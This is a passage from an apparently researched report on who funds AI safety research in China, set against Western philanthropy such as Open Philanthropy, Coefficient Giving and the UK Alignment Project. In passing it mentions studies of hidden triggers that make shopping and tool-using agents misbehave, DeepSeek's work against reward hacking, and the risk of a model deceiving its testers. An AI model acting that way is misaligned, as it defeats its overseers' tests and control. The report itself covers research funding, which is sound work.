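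The last topic in the table could be frontier safety research, since a team might measure whether an agent stops when told to, keeps to its permissions and reports honestly on what it has done. But the title would also allow a team to measure whether a customer-service agent sticks to the company's script. If Ant funded one project on each topic, control of agents would get 300,000 of 7.8 million yuan, or about 4%.

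An older Ant fund, run with CCF, had spent more than 50 million yuan (about $7 million) on over 150 projects since 2020, according to AntTech's *Explore the 2025 CCF‑Ant Research Fund* (2025). That is about a fifth of Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving, and it covered topics from databases to blockchain. The 2025 round included AI security as a theme, and the most obviously relevant topic was defence against face-swaps that fool identity checks. This is a sensible topic for a payments company, but it concerns fraud rather than catastrophe.

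Companies also commission individual projects. Xi'an Jiaotong University lists one on testing and improving the safety of large models, which ByteDance funded from December 2024 to December 2025. It fits the second criterion well and possibly the third, although *anquan* ("safety") in the title could refer mainly to content. It fails the first criterion because the university classes it as a "horizontal project", the usual Chinese term for research that an outside client such as a company pays for under contract.

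Some support involves no grant. Researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI team worked with Peking University on hidden triggers that make AI agents misbehave while shopping online or using software tools. Tencent contributed its employees' time to what Concordia AI defines as frontier safety research, but the company has an obvious interest in knowing how to protect such agents.

### University gifts, fellowships and "AI for good"

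A donor who gives to a university's AI institute may unknowingly pay for safety research. Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced an AI Future Fund in July 2025 to attract young researchers from around the world. Its School of Artificial Intelligence started the fund with support from alumni in China and abroad, according to GMT8 Press's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University announces the release of AI Future Fund* (2025). Part of the money is for a Research Seed Plan.

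Concordia AI's 2024 list of key safety groups included the university's AI Security Lab, so a young alignment researcher there might well benefit from the fund. Donations from alumni in China would meet the first two criteria. Donations from alumni abroad might not meet the second, and any money alumni invested for a return would fail the first. It is unclear whether the donations meet the third, because the fund's stated purpose is to support AI talent in general.

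Fellowships from AI companies could meet all three criteria. If a Chinese company paid a doctoral student's living costs, claimed no rights over the thesis and let the student work on deception by AI models, that would be a gift for frontier safety research. An internship would not qualify, because the company gets the student's labour. It is unclear whether any Chinese company has funded such a student. One fellowship would be far too small to count as funding at scale, but a few dozen could matter a great deal to the graduates Corvino describes.

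"AI for good" programmes are much less likely to count. They typically apply AI to a social problem such as diagnosing disease or helping people with disabilities. Such a donation can meet the first two criteria and do a lot of good, but better diagnosis does not make advanced AI less dangerous. A programme would meet the third criterion only if it also paid for something like research on how to stop people from using medical models to design pathogens.

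### Giving abroad

Chinese donors could also support AI safety groups in other countries, but large gifts abroad of any kind have been rare. *China's philanthropy scene is growing* (Lieberman, 2020), citing Harvard's China Philanthropy Project, reports that only two of China's top 100 donors in 2018 gave to anyone outside the mainland. The largest of these gifts, more than $64 million from the Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma, went to Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank. This gift meets the first two criteria but fails the third.

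Ruth Shapiro, who runs the Centre for Asian Philanthropy and Society in Hong Kong, told Lieberman that people on Chinese social media had criticised rich compatriots for giving to Yale or Harvard while there were still great needs at home. A donor who is nervous about funding Harvard would presumably also be nervous about funding a small institute in Berkeley.

The 2018 figure is only a rough guide. It predates the present wave of AI companies and the fortunes they have made. It also covers only the biggest donors, 115 of whom gave more than 50 million yuan each that year. A gift of $1 million would transform a small safety group but would be far too small to put the donor on that list. It is unclear whether a mainland or Hong Kong donor has made such a gift. A large enough one would disprove the claim that no Chinese donor has made a sizeable grant to anyone, even if it did nothing for researchers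 in China.

None of the cases clearly meets all three criteria, mostly because donors who ask for nothing back tend to fund science or universities in general, while companies that pay for named work on AI security usually want a share of the results.

| Case | Gift? | Chinese and private? | Severe AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen Chao's Xplorer Prize | Yes | Yes | Possibly, depending on how he spends it |
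| Tencent and Baidu funds with CCF | No | Yes | Depends on the topic |
| Ant Group's AGI fund | Doubtful; aims to meet industry's needs | Yes | One topic in 26, possibly |
| ByteDance project on model safety | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong alumni fund | Probably | Partly | Not specified |
| Company fellowships | Depends on the terms | Yes | Unknown |
| "AI for good" programmes | Often | Yes | Usually not |
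| Jack Ma's Hong Kong gift | Yes | Yes | No |

### Following the money through research papers

Published papers offer a more direct test than programme rules. Scientists usually name their funders at the end of a paper, and some companies require it. Tencent's grantees must include the words "Sponsored by CCF-Tencent Open Fund", and Baidu has a similar rule. Someone could therefore count the private Chinese donors by reading the acknowledgements of the papers in Concordia AI's database.

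The sample would have to be fairly large. If one paper in 20 had support from such a donor, a random sample of ten would still have a 60% chance of including no donor-funded papers (0.95 to the power of ten), so finding none would prove little. With 57 papers, that chance falls to about 5%. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese frontier safety papers in April 2026, according to EconoTimes, so a single month's output would almost be enough. The actual chance of missing every donor would be somewhat higher, because one laboratory often publishes several papers on the same grant.

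Even a complete count would miss some private money. A young scientist who received part of Tencent's donation to NSFC might thank only NSFC. A donation that paid for a building, or for an institute's general budget, might not appear in any paper. Acknowledgements would also reveal little about independent organisations that mainly write policy reports and hold meetings. The count could also be too high, since a donor named in a paper with authors in several countries may have funded only the foreign authors.

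Without such a count, the case that no Chinese gifts fund AI risk research rests on the published rules of funding programmes and the impressions of people who know the field.

### Why the records cannot settle it

Charity statistics are too coarse to show whether any Chinese gifts fund AI risk research. EconoTimes points out that *Giving China 2024* does not list money for AI safety separately within its "scientific research" category. A gift of 10 million yuan to an alignment laboratory would be less than 0.1% of the category's total.

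Any unnoticed gift is also most likely to have gone to a university. Universities house 20 of the 28 key safety groups that Concordia AI identified in July 2026, and a large general gift could support one of them for years without anyone outside the university knowing.

Independent organisations are even harder to assess. Corvino, in ChinaTalk, calls them "generally thinly staffed or financially opaque". Chinese law requires charities to disclose their finances, but a group that works on AI safety need not be a registered charity. A small staff probably means a small budget, but the money could still have come from a Chinese businessman, a foreign foundation or consulting fees.

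The claim that no dedicated Chinese funder exists has the best support of the three. Chinese companies publicly advertise research grants as small as 80,000 yuan, so a foundation that wanted to build up a whole field would probably advertise too. The claim could still be wrong if, for example, the science fund of Midea's founder, which reportedly lists AI as a subject, has a standing programme on catastrophic risk.

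No Chinese donor is publicly known to have made a sizeable grant to anyone for AI risk research, but an unlabelled gift to a university or a gift abroad could easily have gone unnoticed. It also has not been proven that Chinese donations support no independent organisation, because Corvino's "basically no money" would fit a donor who quietly covers the rent and two salaries just as well as no donor at all.

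## How Western donors paid for a nonprofit AI safety sector

The American record is much easier to check than the Chinese one, because the field's largest funder has published many of its grants with their dates, amounts and often the reasons for them. A few rich people paid for new research centres, a think tank and small institutes, which gave younger researchers somewhere to work.

The field began before donors made large gifts to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at any mental task. MIRI turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade. A small group of private donors supported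 the early work, and the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's main backer.

### From Musk's gift to a dedicated funder

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risk (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). The institute used the gift to run an open competition. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, it planned to award about $6 million in the first round to projects by individuals and small teams and to new centres on policy and forecasting. Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute on the proposals and gave it a grant.

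Open Philanthropy grew out of the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that when the couple began, most people advised them to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far". They had no fixed idea of where to give, so they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to set up a separate team that would research causes and recommend grants to them and other donors. This team became Open Philanthropy. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it began offering free advice to anyone who wanted to give away a large sum.

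Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Its early grants, together with Musk's gift, came to about $105 million:

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute (from Musk) | $10 million | Research grants by open competition |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years | A new academic centre |
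| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Support for an existing institute |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support, with a seat on the board |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | General support |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years | A new think tank |

### What the early grants made possible

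The Berkeley grant shows how a gift could start an institution. It went to Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But most of this money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a new centre without substantially more.

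The new grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought he could spend in the first year. The long-term support made it easier for him to recruit. Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it easier for other researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help make the subject a normal part of computer science.

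Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. It eventually renewed the grant with almost $12 million over five more years.

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's main research programme, "Agent Foundations", especially difficult to evaluate because it was so unusual, and set up a review of five of MIRI's best papers and results from 2015 and 2016. Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about the research but gave $500,000 because of other considerations. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records the following year's grant, which raised its support to $1.25 million a year.

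A programme that funds only the work its reviewers rate most highly would probably have rejected MIRI. Open Philanthropy could take the risk because its staff had studied the field and its donors were willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large benefit. Because the money was general support, MIRI could spend it on whatever it needed, including salaries. None of the large Chinese science programmes seems to offer this kind of funding to a small independent organisation.

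The think tank at Georgetown University does the kind of policy research that the main Chinese science programmes leave out. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* reports funding of $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year. In August 2021 the centre received another $38.9 million over three years, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. Not all of this money went to work on AI risk, because the centre analyses policy on technology and security more broadly.

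Much smaller grants helped individuals. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* describes a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for programmers and other technical people who were considering a career in AI risk. MIRI planned to give them stipends and guidance so they could afford to leave their jobs. The aspiring safety researchers whom Corvino met in Beijing needed similar support.

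Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became another large donor. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. The fund gave about $53 million to AI safety projects in roughly its first five years, including about $30 million in 2023.

Tallinn, Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna all gave from personal fortunes, so they did not have to persuade shareholders or a ministry that AI risk was worth funding. Most American donors to computing gave more conventionally. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That gift was more than three times the total in the table above. A few unusual donors accounted for the difference between the two countries, since American philanthropy as a whole had not embraced AI risk any more than Chinese philanthropy has.

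### Spending in 2026

The sums have grown greatly since then. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects two early estimates, one of which covers only money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. The figures for 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Sum | What it covers |
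|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All AI safety spending, as the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated it |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruists, as the advice group 80,000 Hours estimated it |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and building the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion, if Coefficient stays on track | The same |

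These figures are not strictly comparable. The estimate for 2017 must leave out most of the OpenAI grant, because that alone was worth $10 million a year. The later figures are commitments by one funder, and some of the money will take years to reach the recipients. Even so, Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than Tencent's New Cornerstone programme spends on basic science in an average year. Its grantmakers also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

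Coefficient can act quickly. A typical grant needs active approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. He hopes to hire 10 to 30 of them by January 2027 and to have as many as 100 in September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

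Coefficient Giving has also started to look for people to found new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* invites them to propose ambitious AI safety initiatives. To find founders, Coefficient is recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and arranging pitch events. Astral Codex Ten reports that Coefficient will pay up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, or more for teams with a strong record.

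The need for such a search suggests that the Western field has a different problem from the Chinese one. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its own growth. Corvino describes capable people in Beijing who cannot find a salary. If both are right, an extra million dollars could do more good in China than in California, provided a donor could legally and practically get it to the right people.

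Other funders' spending on AI safety is harder to measure. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, reportedly offers AI safety grants of up to $5 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company, could become a much larger funder. It has reportedly pledged a combined total of billions of dollars to health and AI resilience, but how much will pay for research on severe risks is unclear. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that the foundation and Coefficient will be the two main channels for new philanthropy from AI wealth.

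#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project combines private and public money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Total funding has since reached £27 million (roughly $36 million), according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

The contributors include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies; companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 for full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and AISI chose 60.

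Some of the winners are not AI specialists. Economists from Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team will test a way to make the results of training more predictable. A project from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, aims to make an AI system's reasoning easier for people to inspect.

The project is a useful comparison for China because a state agency can choose the research and invite companies and foundations to add money, without relying on a billionaire interested in AI risk. NSFC, China's state science agency, already accepts private contributions, including Tencent's 500 million yuan for young researchers, so a joint fund for alignment would be a small change. But the state would still set the agenda, so the fund would do little for researchers whose questions officials consider unimportant.

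### The sum a Chinese donor would need

Corvino estimates in ChinaTalk that Western philanthropy provides $250 million to $600 million a year for AI safety. The total depends on whether one includes policy work, general AI research at safety-minded organisations and company money, and on whether one counts a grant when the funder approves it or when the recipient spends it.

The range looks reasonable for 2025, since Coefficient's $351 million would fall inside it even without any other funder. It could also hold for 2026, although Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion. The grants to Redwood and Epoch run for two and three years. If the rest of the money lasts about as long, $1 billion would pay for roughly $330 million to $500 million of work a year, which is still inside the range. Corvino expects the total to pass $1 billion by next year.

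One Chinese company, Tencent, has already promised basic science an average of a billion yuan a year, or about $140 million, through New Cornerstone. This is between 23% and 56% of Corvino's estimate of what the whole West gives to AI safety each year, and about one-seventh of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit this year.

However, a Chinese donor would not have to match the West's current spending to start a field. New Cornerstone's average annual spending is three and a half times what effective altruists spent on AI safety in 2019. About nine months of it would cover the six early gifts in the first table, which included funding for two new research institutions. The comparison shows that Chinese donors could have afforded the cost, but not whether Tencent would be willing to pay it, since Tencent has committed this money to other research.

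Salaries could make a Chinese field cost more or less than this suggests. When OpenAI was a new nonprofit, its co-founder Greg Brockman offered 10 leading researchers jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Ten years later, companies were hiring staff away from the nonprofit EleutherAI for three or four times what they earned there. Coefficient now encourages the groups it funds to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. A donor starting today would probably get less research per dollar than donors did in 2016.

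### Too few donors

The Western sector depends heavily on a small number of people. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune supplied most of Coefficient's $7 billion, according to Semafor. If they lost interest or most of their money, many groups would have to shrink or close at about the same time. Open Philanthropy (2017) raised an early concern about this kind of dependence when it explained its OpenAI grant, saying that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's budget. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget, but less comfortable with its share of other AI grantees' budgets.

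Relying on the same few donors can also narrow the research. Applicants learn what the main funder likes, and people who disagree with its assumptions may not apply. Campos and Schiff report criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They trace part of this to the rationalists, a community that formed around MIRI and Yudkowsky's writings and has its own norms of argument.

This objection has some good replies. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI despite doubting its research, and funded academics at Berkeley and policy analysts at Georgetown who worked in quite different ways. The Alignment Project has brought in more funders, along with researchers from economics and other fields. Coefficient also advises outside donors. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, these donors had given most of their $300 million or more to global health by November 2025. When they do fund AI safety,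 they will rely on the same advisers.

New wealth may not solve the problem either. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models future funding with only two sources of new money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. In its most optimistic scenario, the OpenAI Foundation supplies about 57% of the total. Both sources depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI, so they could shrink at the same time.

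Depending on so few donors is a serious weakness in a mature field. It is a weaker reason not to start one, because a new institute with a single donor can look for others once it has work to show them. The more pressing danger for a new Chinese group would be losing its only donor after a year or two, which is a reason to seek commitments as long as Russell's.

### Donors with ties to AI companies

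AI safety donors have long had links to AI developers. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind, which Google later bought, was the first company whose stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence.

Open Philanthropy involved itself more deliberately in OpenAI, to which it granted $30 million. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, though it worked mostly on advancing AI rather than making it safe. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research the grant would fund. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and another director would oversee safety and governance, and he planned to visit the company about once a week.

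Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married, and he also works at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

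The OpenAI grant also raises the possibility that donors worried about AI risk helped to increase it. Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million over its first four years, around a third of it from Musk. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit board so that it could raise far more money. Funders now ask Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

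In Open Philanthropy's defence, OpenAI was likely to matter a great deal with or without the grant, and a board member could at least argue for more alignment research, though it is hard to tell whether this worked. But the case shows that a donation to an AI developer, even a nonprofit one, can pay for the technology that worries the donor. A grant to an independent research centre carries less of this risk.

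The conflicts of interest may soon grow. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A nonprofit whose largest donors hold Anthropic shares might hesitate to recommend a rule that would halve Anthropic's value, even if no donor asked it to keep quiet.

Coefficient has tried to limit the problem for its own investments. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and it will now donate any shares it receives to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies. The rule is sensible, but it does not cover the fortunes of new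 donors who made their money at Anthropic or OpenAI.

China would probably have a similar problem, because many of the companies and founders rich enough to fund a field, including Tencent and ByteDance's Zhang Yiming, have large interests in AI. A donor such as He Xiangjian, who made his money in home appliances, would have less to lose from criticism of AI developers.

### Did donors create the field or follow it?

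Donors deserve only part of the credit for the Western field. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, about the podcaster Nathan Labenz's visit there, gives them nearly all of it, tracing essentially the whole field to cases where "a few weird people convince one wealthy patron" and pursue an unpopular idea for a decade. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been working on AI risk for years before the large gifts, and Russell was already an eminent professor with several grants. One could argue that the donors merely noticed a promising group and that the field would have grown anyway as AI improved.

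The Berkeley centre is the best evidence against this view. Russell was not planning to announce it without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder who would provide enough soon. This account comes from Open Philanthropy, which had an interest in thinking its money mattered. But it wrote the account when it made the grant, before it knew whether the centre would succeed, and Berkeley's staff reviewed the account.

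Even here, the gift may only have helped the centre open sooner. Russell had also applied for $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research for the American government. Competition was fierce, and Open Philanthropy did not expect a decision until months after January 2017. If Russell had won, he might have opened a similar centre with public money a year or so later. The evidence is simpler for the Georgetown think tank. Good Ventures credits Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant with getting it started, and a $55 million gift for a new think tank is hard to replace.

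Most likely, researchers supplied the ideas and donors let many more people work on them. Donors probably made the most difference before about 2020, when few governments or companies would have paid for the same research. Today a good alignment researcher in Britain or the United States can also apply to a government programme or join an AI company, so losing any one donor would matter less than it would have in 2016.

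## Who pays for AI safety research in China

Chinese research on severe AI risk has grown quickly without any publicly known large donor. Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes. Most of the money probably comes from AI developers and from the state, which supports universities and several large laboratories. Little is public about what either spends on safety, so the researchers' employers are the best clue to who pays.

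### What Concordia AI counted

The figures come from the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's annual survey, released on 14 July. The 2024 edition put output at nearly 15 papers a month. On these figures, monthly output has almost quadrupled in two years, and the number of key research groups listed has risen from 11 to 28.

Some of that growth could come from changes in how papers were counted. For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected preprints and papers that fitted its broad definition of frontier safety. Relevance is a matter of judgment, and a slightly more generous reviewer would include more papers.

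The rise from 36 to 57 is more reliable because both figures come from the same edition, but it compares only two months. If papers appeared independently and at a constant rate, two months would differ by that much about one time in 25. The real chance is higher because researchers tend to finish papers just before conference deadlines. The growth is probably real, but the 58% increase could be well above or below the underlying trend.

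EconoTimes points out that the counts measure publications, not funding or full-time jobs. Concordia AI and Corvino can therefore both be right. A university group can publish more every year with doctoral students who then leave for ordinary technology jobs, so the number of papers can rise while the number of careers in AI safety stays about the same.

The research may also be cheap. Ant Group pays 300,000 yuan for a one-year project. At that price per paper, the 684 frontier safety papers that April's rate implies for a year would cost about 205 million yuan, or $29 million. This is a rough guess, since such grants may not cover a professor's salary or all of the computing, but one project often produces several papers. Even three times that amount would be only about 1% of NSFC's budget. The state could therefore be paying for nearly all of this research without a large programme for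 it.

### The state's share

Universities house 20 of the 28 key groups. China's leading universities are public, so the state supports these groups through salaries and buildings whatever they study. Professors look for project money from NSFC, the ministries and companies.

It is unclear how much NSFC or the ministries spend on research into alignment or loss of control. NSFC's records may list a safety grant under machine learning or information security. A call for proposals that named alignment would be better evidence of official priorities than a large sum spread across ordinary grants, because officials would have chosen the subject of the call, while the grants would mainly show that scientists had interested their reviewers.

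Official priorities have traditionally been closer to everyday harms. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities began to build a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026 to address risks including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model that scores very well on tests for both could still help someone make a pathogen.

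However, priorities are changing. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times opinion piece that draws on Concordia AI's survey, describes concern shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as companies release agents that act on a user's behalf. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Researchers working on these subjects can now cite official concern in their grant applications, which should help them even if no new money is set aside.

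### State-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Lab co-authors about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's count, which would be five or six of those from April. According to ChinaTalk, the laboratory has a programme for safe and trustworthy AI and this year released a safety platform called Shu'an. It also worked with Concordia AI on a strategy for managing severe risks, and published it with results from its own tests of frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the tests build on other countries' best practices.

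Shanghai AI Lab also develops the InternLM family of models, so its safety researchers have access to models, computing power and engineers that a small institute could not afford. But they compete for the laboratory's resources with colleagues who make models more capable, and the laboratory has some interest in concluding that its own models are safe.

Corvino says safety work also competes for resources at the other large state institutions that do it, none of which has safety as a main focus. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains models such as Emu3.5. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under the industry ministry that covers many other subjects. Their total budgets would therefore greatly overstate what the state spends on catastrophic risk.

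The state also pays for people to write technical standards. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has a new working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. His deputies come from the national cyber incident response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, an IT security evaluation centre and CAICT. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

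TC260's priorities for 2026 include AI agent safety, guardrails (controls that stop a system from doing forbidden things), personal data, and chatbots that imitate people. If regulators enforce a standard for agents, every developer would have to meet it. Corvino considers TC260 arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China, but says it has few positions.

### A safety association without a budget

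The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British AI Security Institute, began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, BAAI, CAICT and other institutions. According to ChinaTalk, it had no budget or staff of its own. Its members' employers therefore paid for any time the members spent on it.

This arrangement let the association start work quickly with well-known experts, and it gave foreign governments a group to talk to about frontier risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but also describes substantial challenges for it at home.

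The association can also bring developers together. CAICT had earlier organised safety commitments by Chinese companies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, companies repeated these commitments under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not join this second round.

But a network without a budget cannot run a grant programme like Britain's Alignment Project or hire the graduates whom Corvino met in Beijing. A Chinese donor could in principle pay for such a programme under the association. This would create more posts, though they would still be close to the state.

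### What developers spend

ByteDance has announced the clearest investment in AI safety by a Chinese developer. Its AI research unit, Seed, has formed an Alignment and Preparedness team and is looking for 10 researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The team will check models for safety throughout their development, build automated tests and prepare for future risks.

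Ten researchers would be a small team for a company of ByteDance's size. Even at an assumed $500,000 each, their pay would total $5 million a year. Computing could cost much more. Seed has promised the team computing power and other resources comparable to what its frontier model teams have, which would allow much larger experiments than most universities can run. The hiring also moves some of the work to China, since the ByteDance researchers on Concordia AI's 2024 list were based in the United States.

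Other developers appear to do some safety work as part of ordinary engineering. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from "reward hacking", or earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. This work is relevant to alignment, but it also improves the product, so a company would have a reason to pay for it even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

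Companies have less commercial reason to publish unflattering test results. The Korea Times, citing Concordia AI, reports that only five of China's 10 leading developers published safety evaluation results alongside any model they released over the past year. The other five may still have paid for tests and kept the results to themselves. According to AI Frontiers, no Chinese company that signed the 2024 Seoul international safety commitments had fulfilled them, though it also calls compliance elsewhere patchy.

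#### A proposal to spend 10%

Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua University scientist and former president of Baidu, has reportedly proposed that AI developers and state AI funds spend at least 10% of their money on research into AI risks. It is unclear whether any of them has adopted the target.

A developer that spent 10 billion yuan a year on AI research would owe 1 billion yuan under the rule. That is about as much as Tencent's New Cornerstone programme provides in an average year, and roughly five times the 205 million yuan that all of China's frontier safety papers might cost. One large company that followed the rule could therefore change the field more than most donors could.

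Chinese developers could easily meet the target on paper by counting the money they already have to spend on blocked words, data protection and sensitive questions as "safety". To be useful, the rule would have to exclude this spending and let an outsider check the accounts. Even then, the companies and state funds would choose the research, so a researcher who wanted to criticise them would still need another source of money.

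Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chair of BAAI and a partner in a venture capital firm, also thinks current spending is far too low. In September 2026 he told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that the world should put more effort into testing whether models are safe and reliable, relative to extending what they can do. He recalled a Berkeley professor asking at a meeting in Oxford what share of nuclear power research money went to safety. Zhang put the same question to the Yicai reporter, who guessed 95%. Though only a guess, it shows how modest 10% would seem if people thought of AI as they think of nuclear reactors.

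### What customers buy

The internet regulator's filing requirement gives commercial safety firms a large potential market. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, according to ChinaTalk. If they had paid an online vendor the highest quoted price, 80,000 yuan, for each filing, the total would be more than 480 million yuan over several years.

That is about 0.5% of the 89 billion yuan that the compliance company BotSmart gives as the size of China's AI safety market in 2024 alone. BotSmart's figure must therefore be badly inflated or consist almost entirely of something else, such as general cybersecurity. Its forecast is also inconsistent. BotSmart expects the market to grow 22.3% a year and reach 242 billion yuan by 2028, but reaching that size would require growth of about 28% a year.

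Some client fees pay for research on severe risks. The developer Zhipu has said it uses services from the internet company NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Another AI company, SenseTime, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI. RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has, so it is unclear whether its work on severe risks is a real business or mostly a hope. BotSmart also offers to test whether a model is ideologically acceptable, and it sells an AI pen.

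The state also indirectly pays some of these bills. Many cities and districts offer rewards, research money or cheaper computing to companies whose models have passed filing. The advertised sums can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of yuan, far more than a vendor charges for the paperwork. Companies often must compete for the money or meet other conditions, such as registering locally, so a small start-up cannot rely on it.

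Demand for more serious testing could grow if regulators held companies responsible for what their agents do. A list of blocked words cannot prevent an agent from sending money to the wrong account, so a company that might face prosecution would want testers who tried to make the agent misbehave. But many Chinese companies may need less testing of their own because they build on open models that have already been through regulatory review. In either case, commercial testing firms will mostly study risks that a client might be punished for. Clients have little reason to pay for research on whether a future model could deceive all of its testers.

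### Concordia AI and foreign foundations

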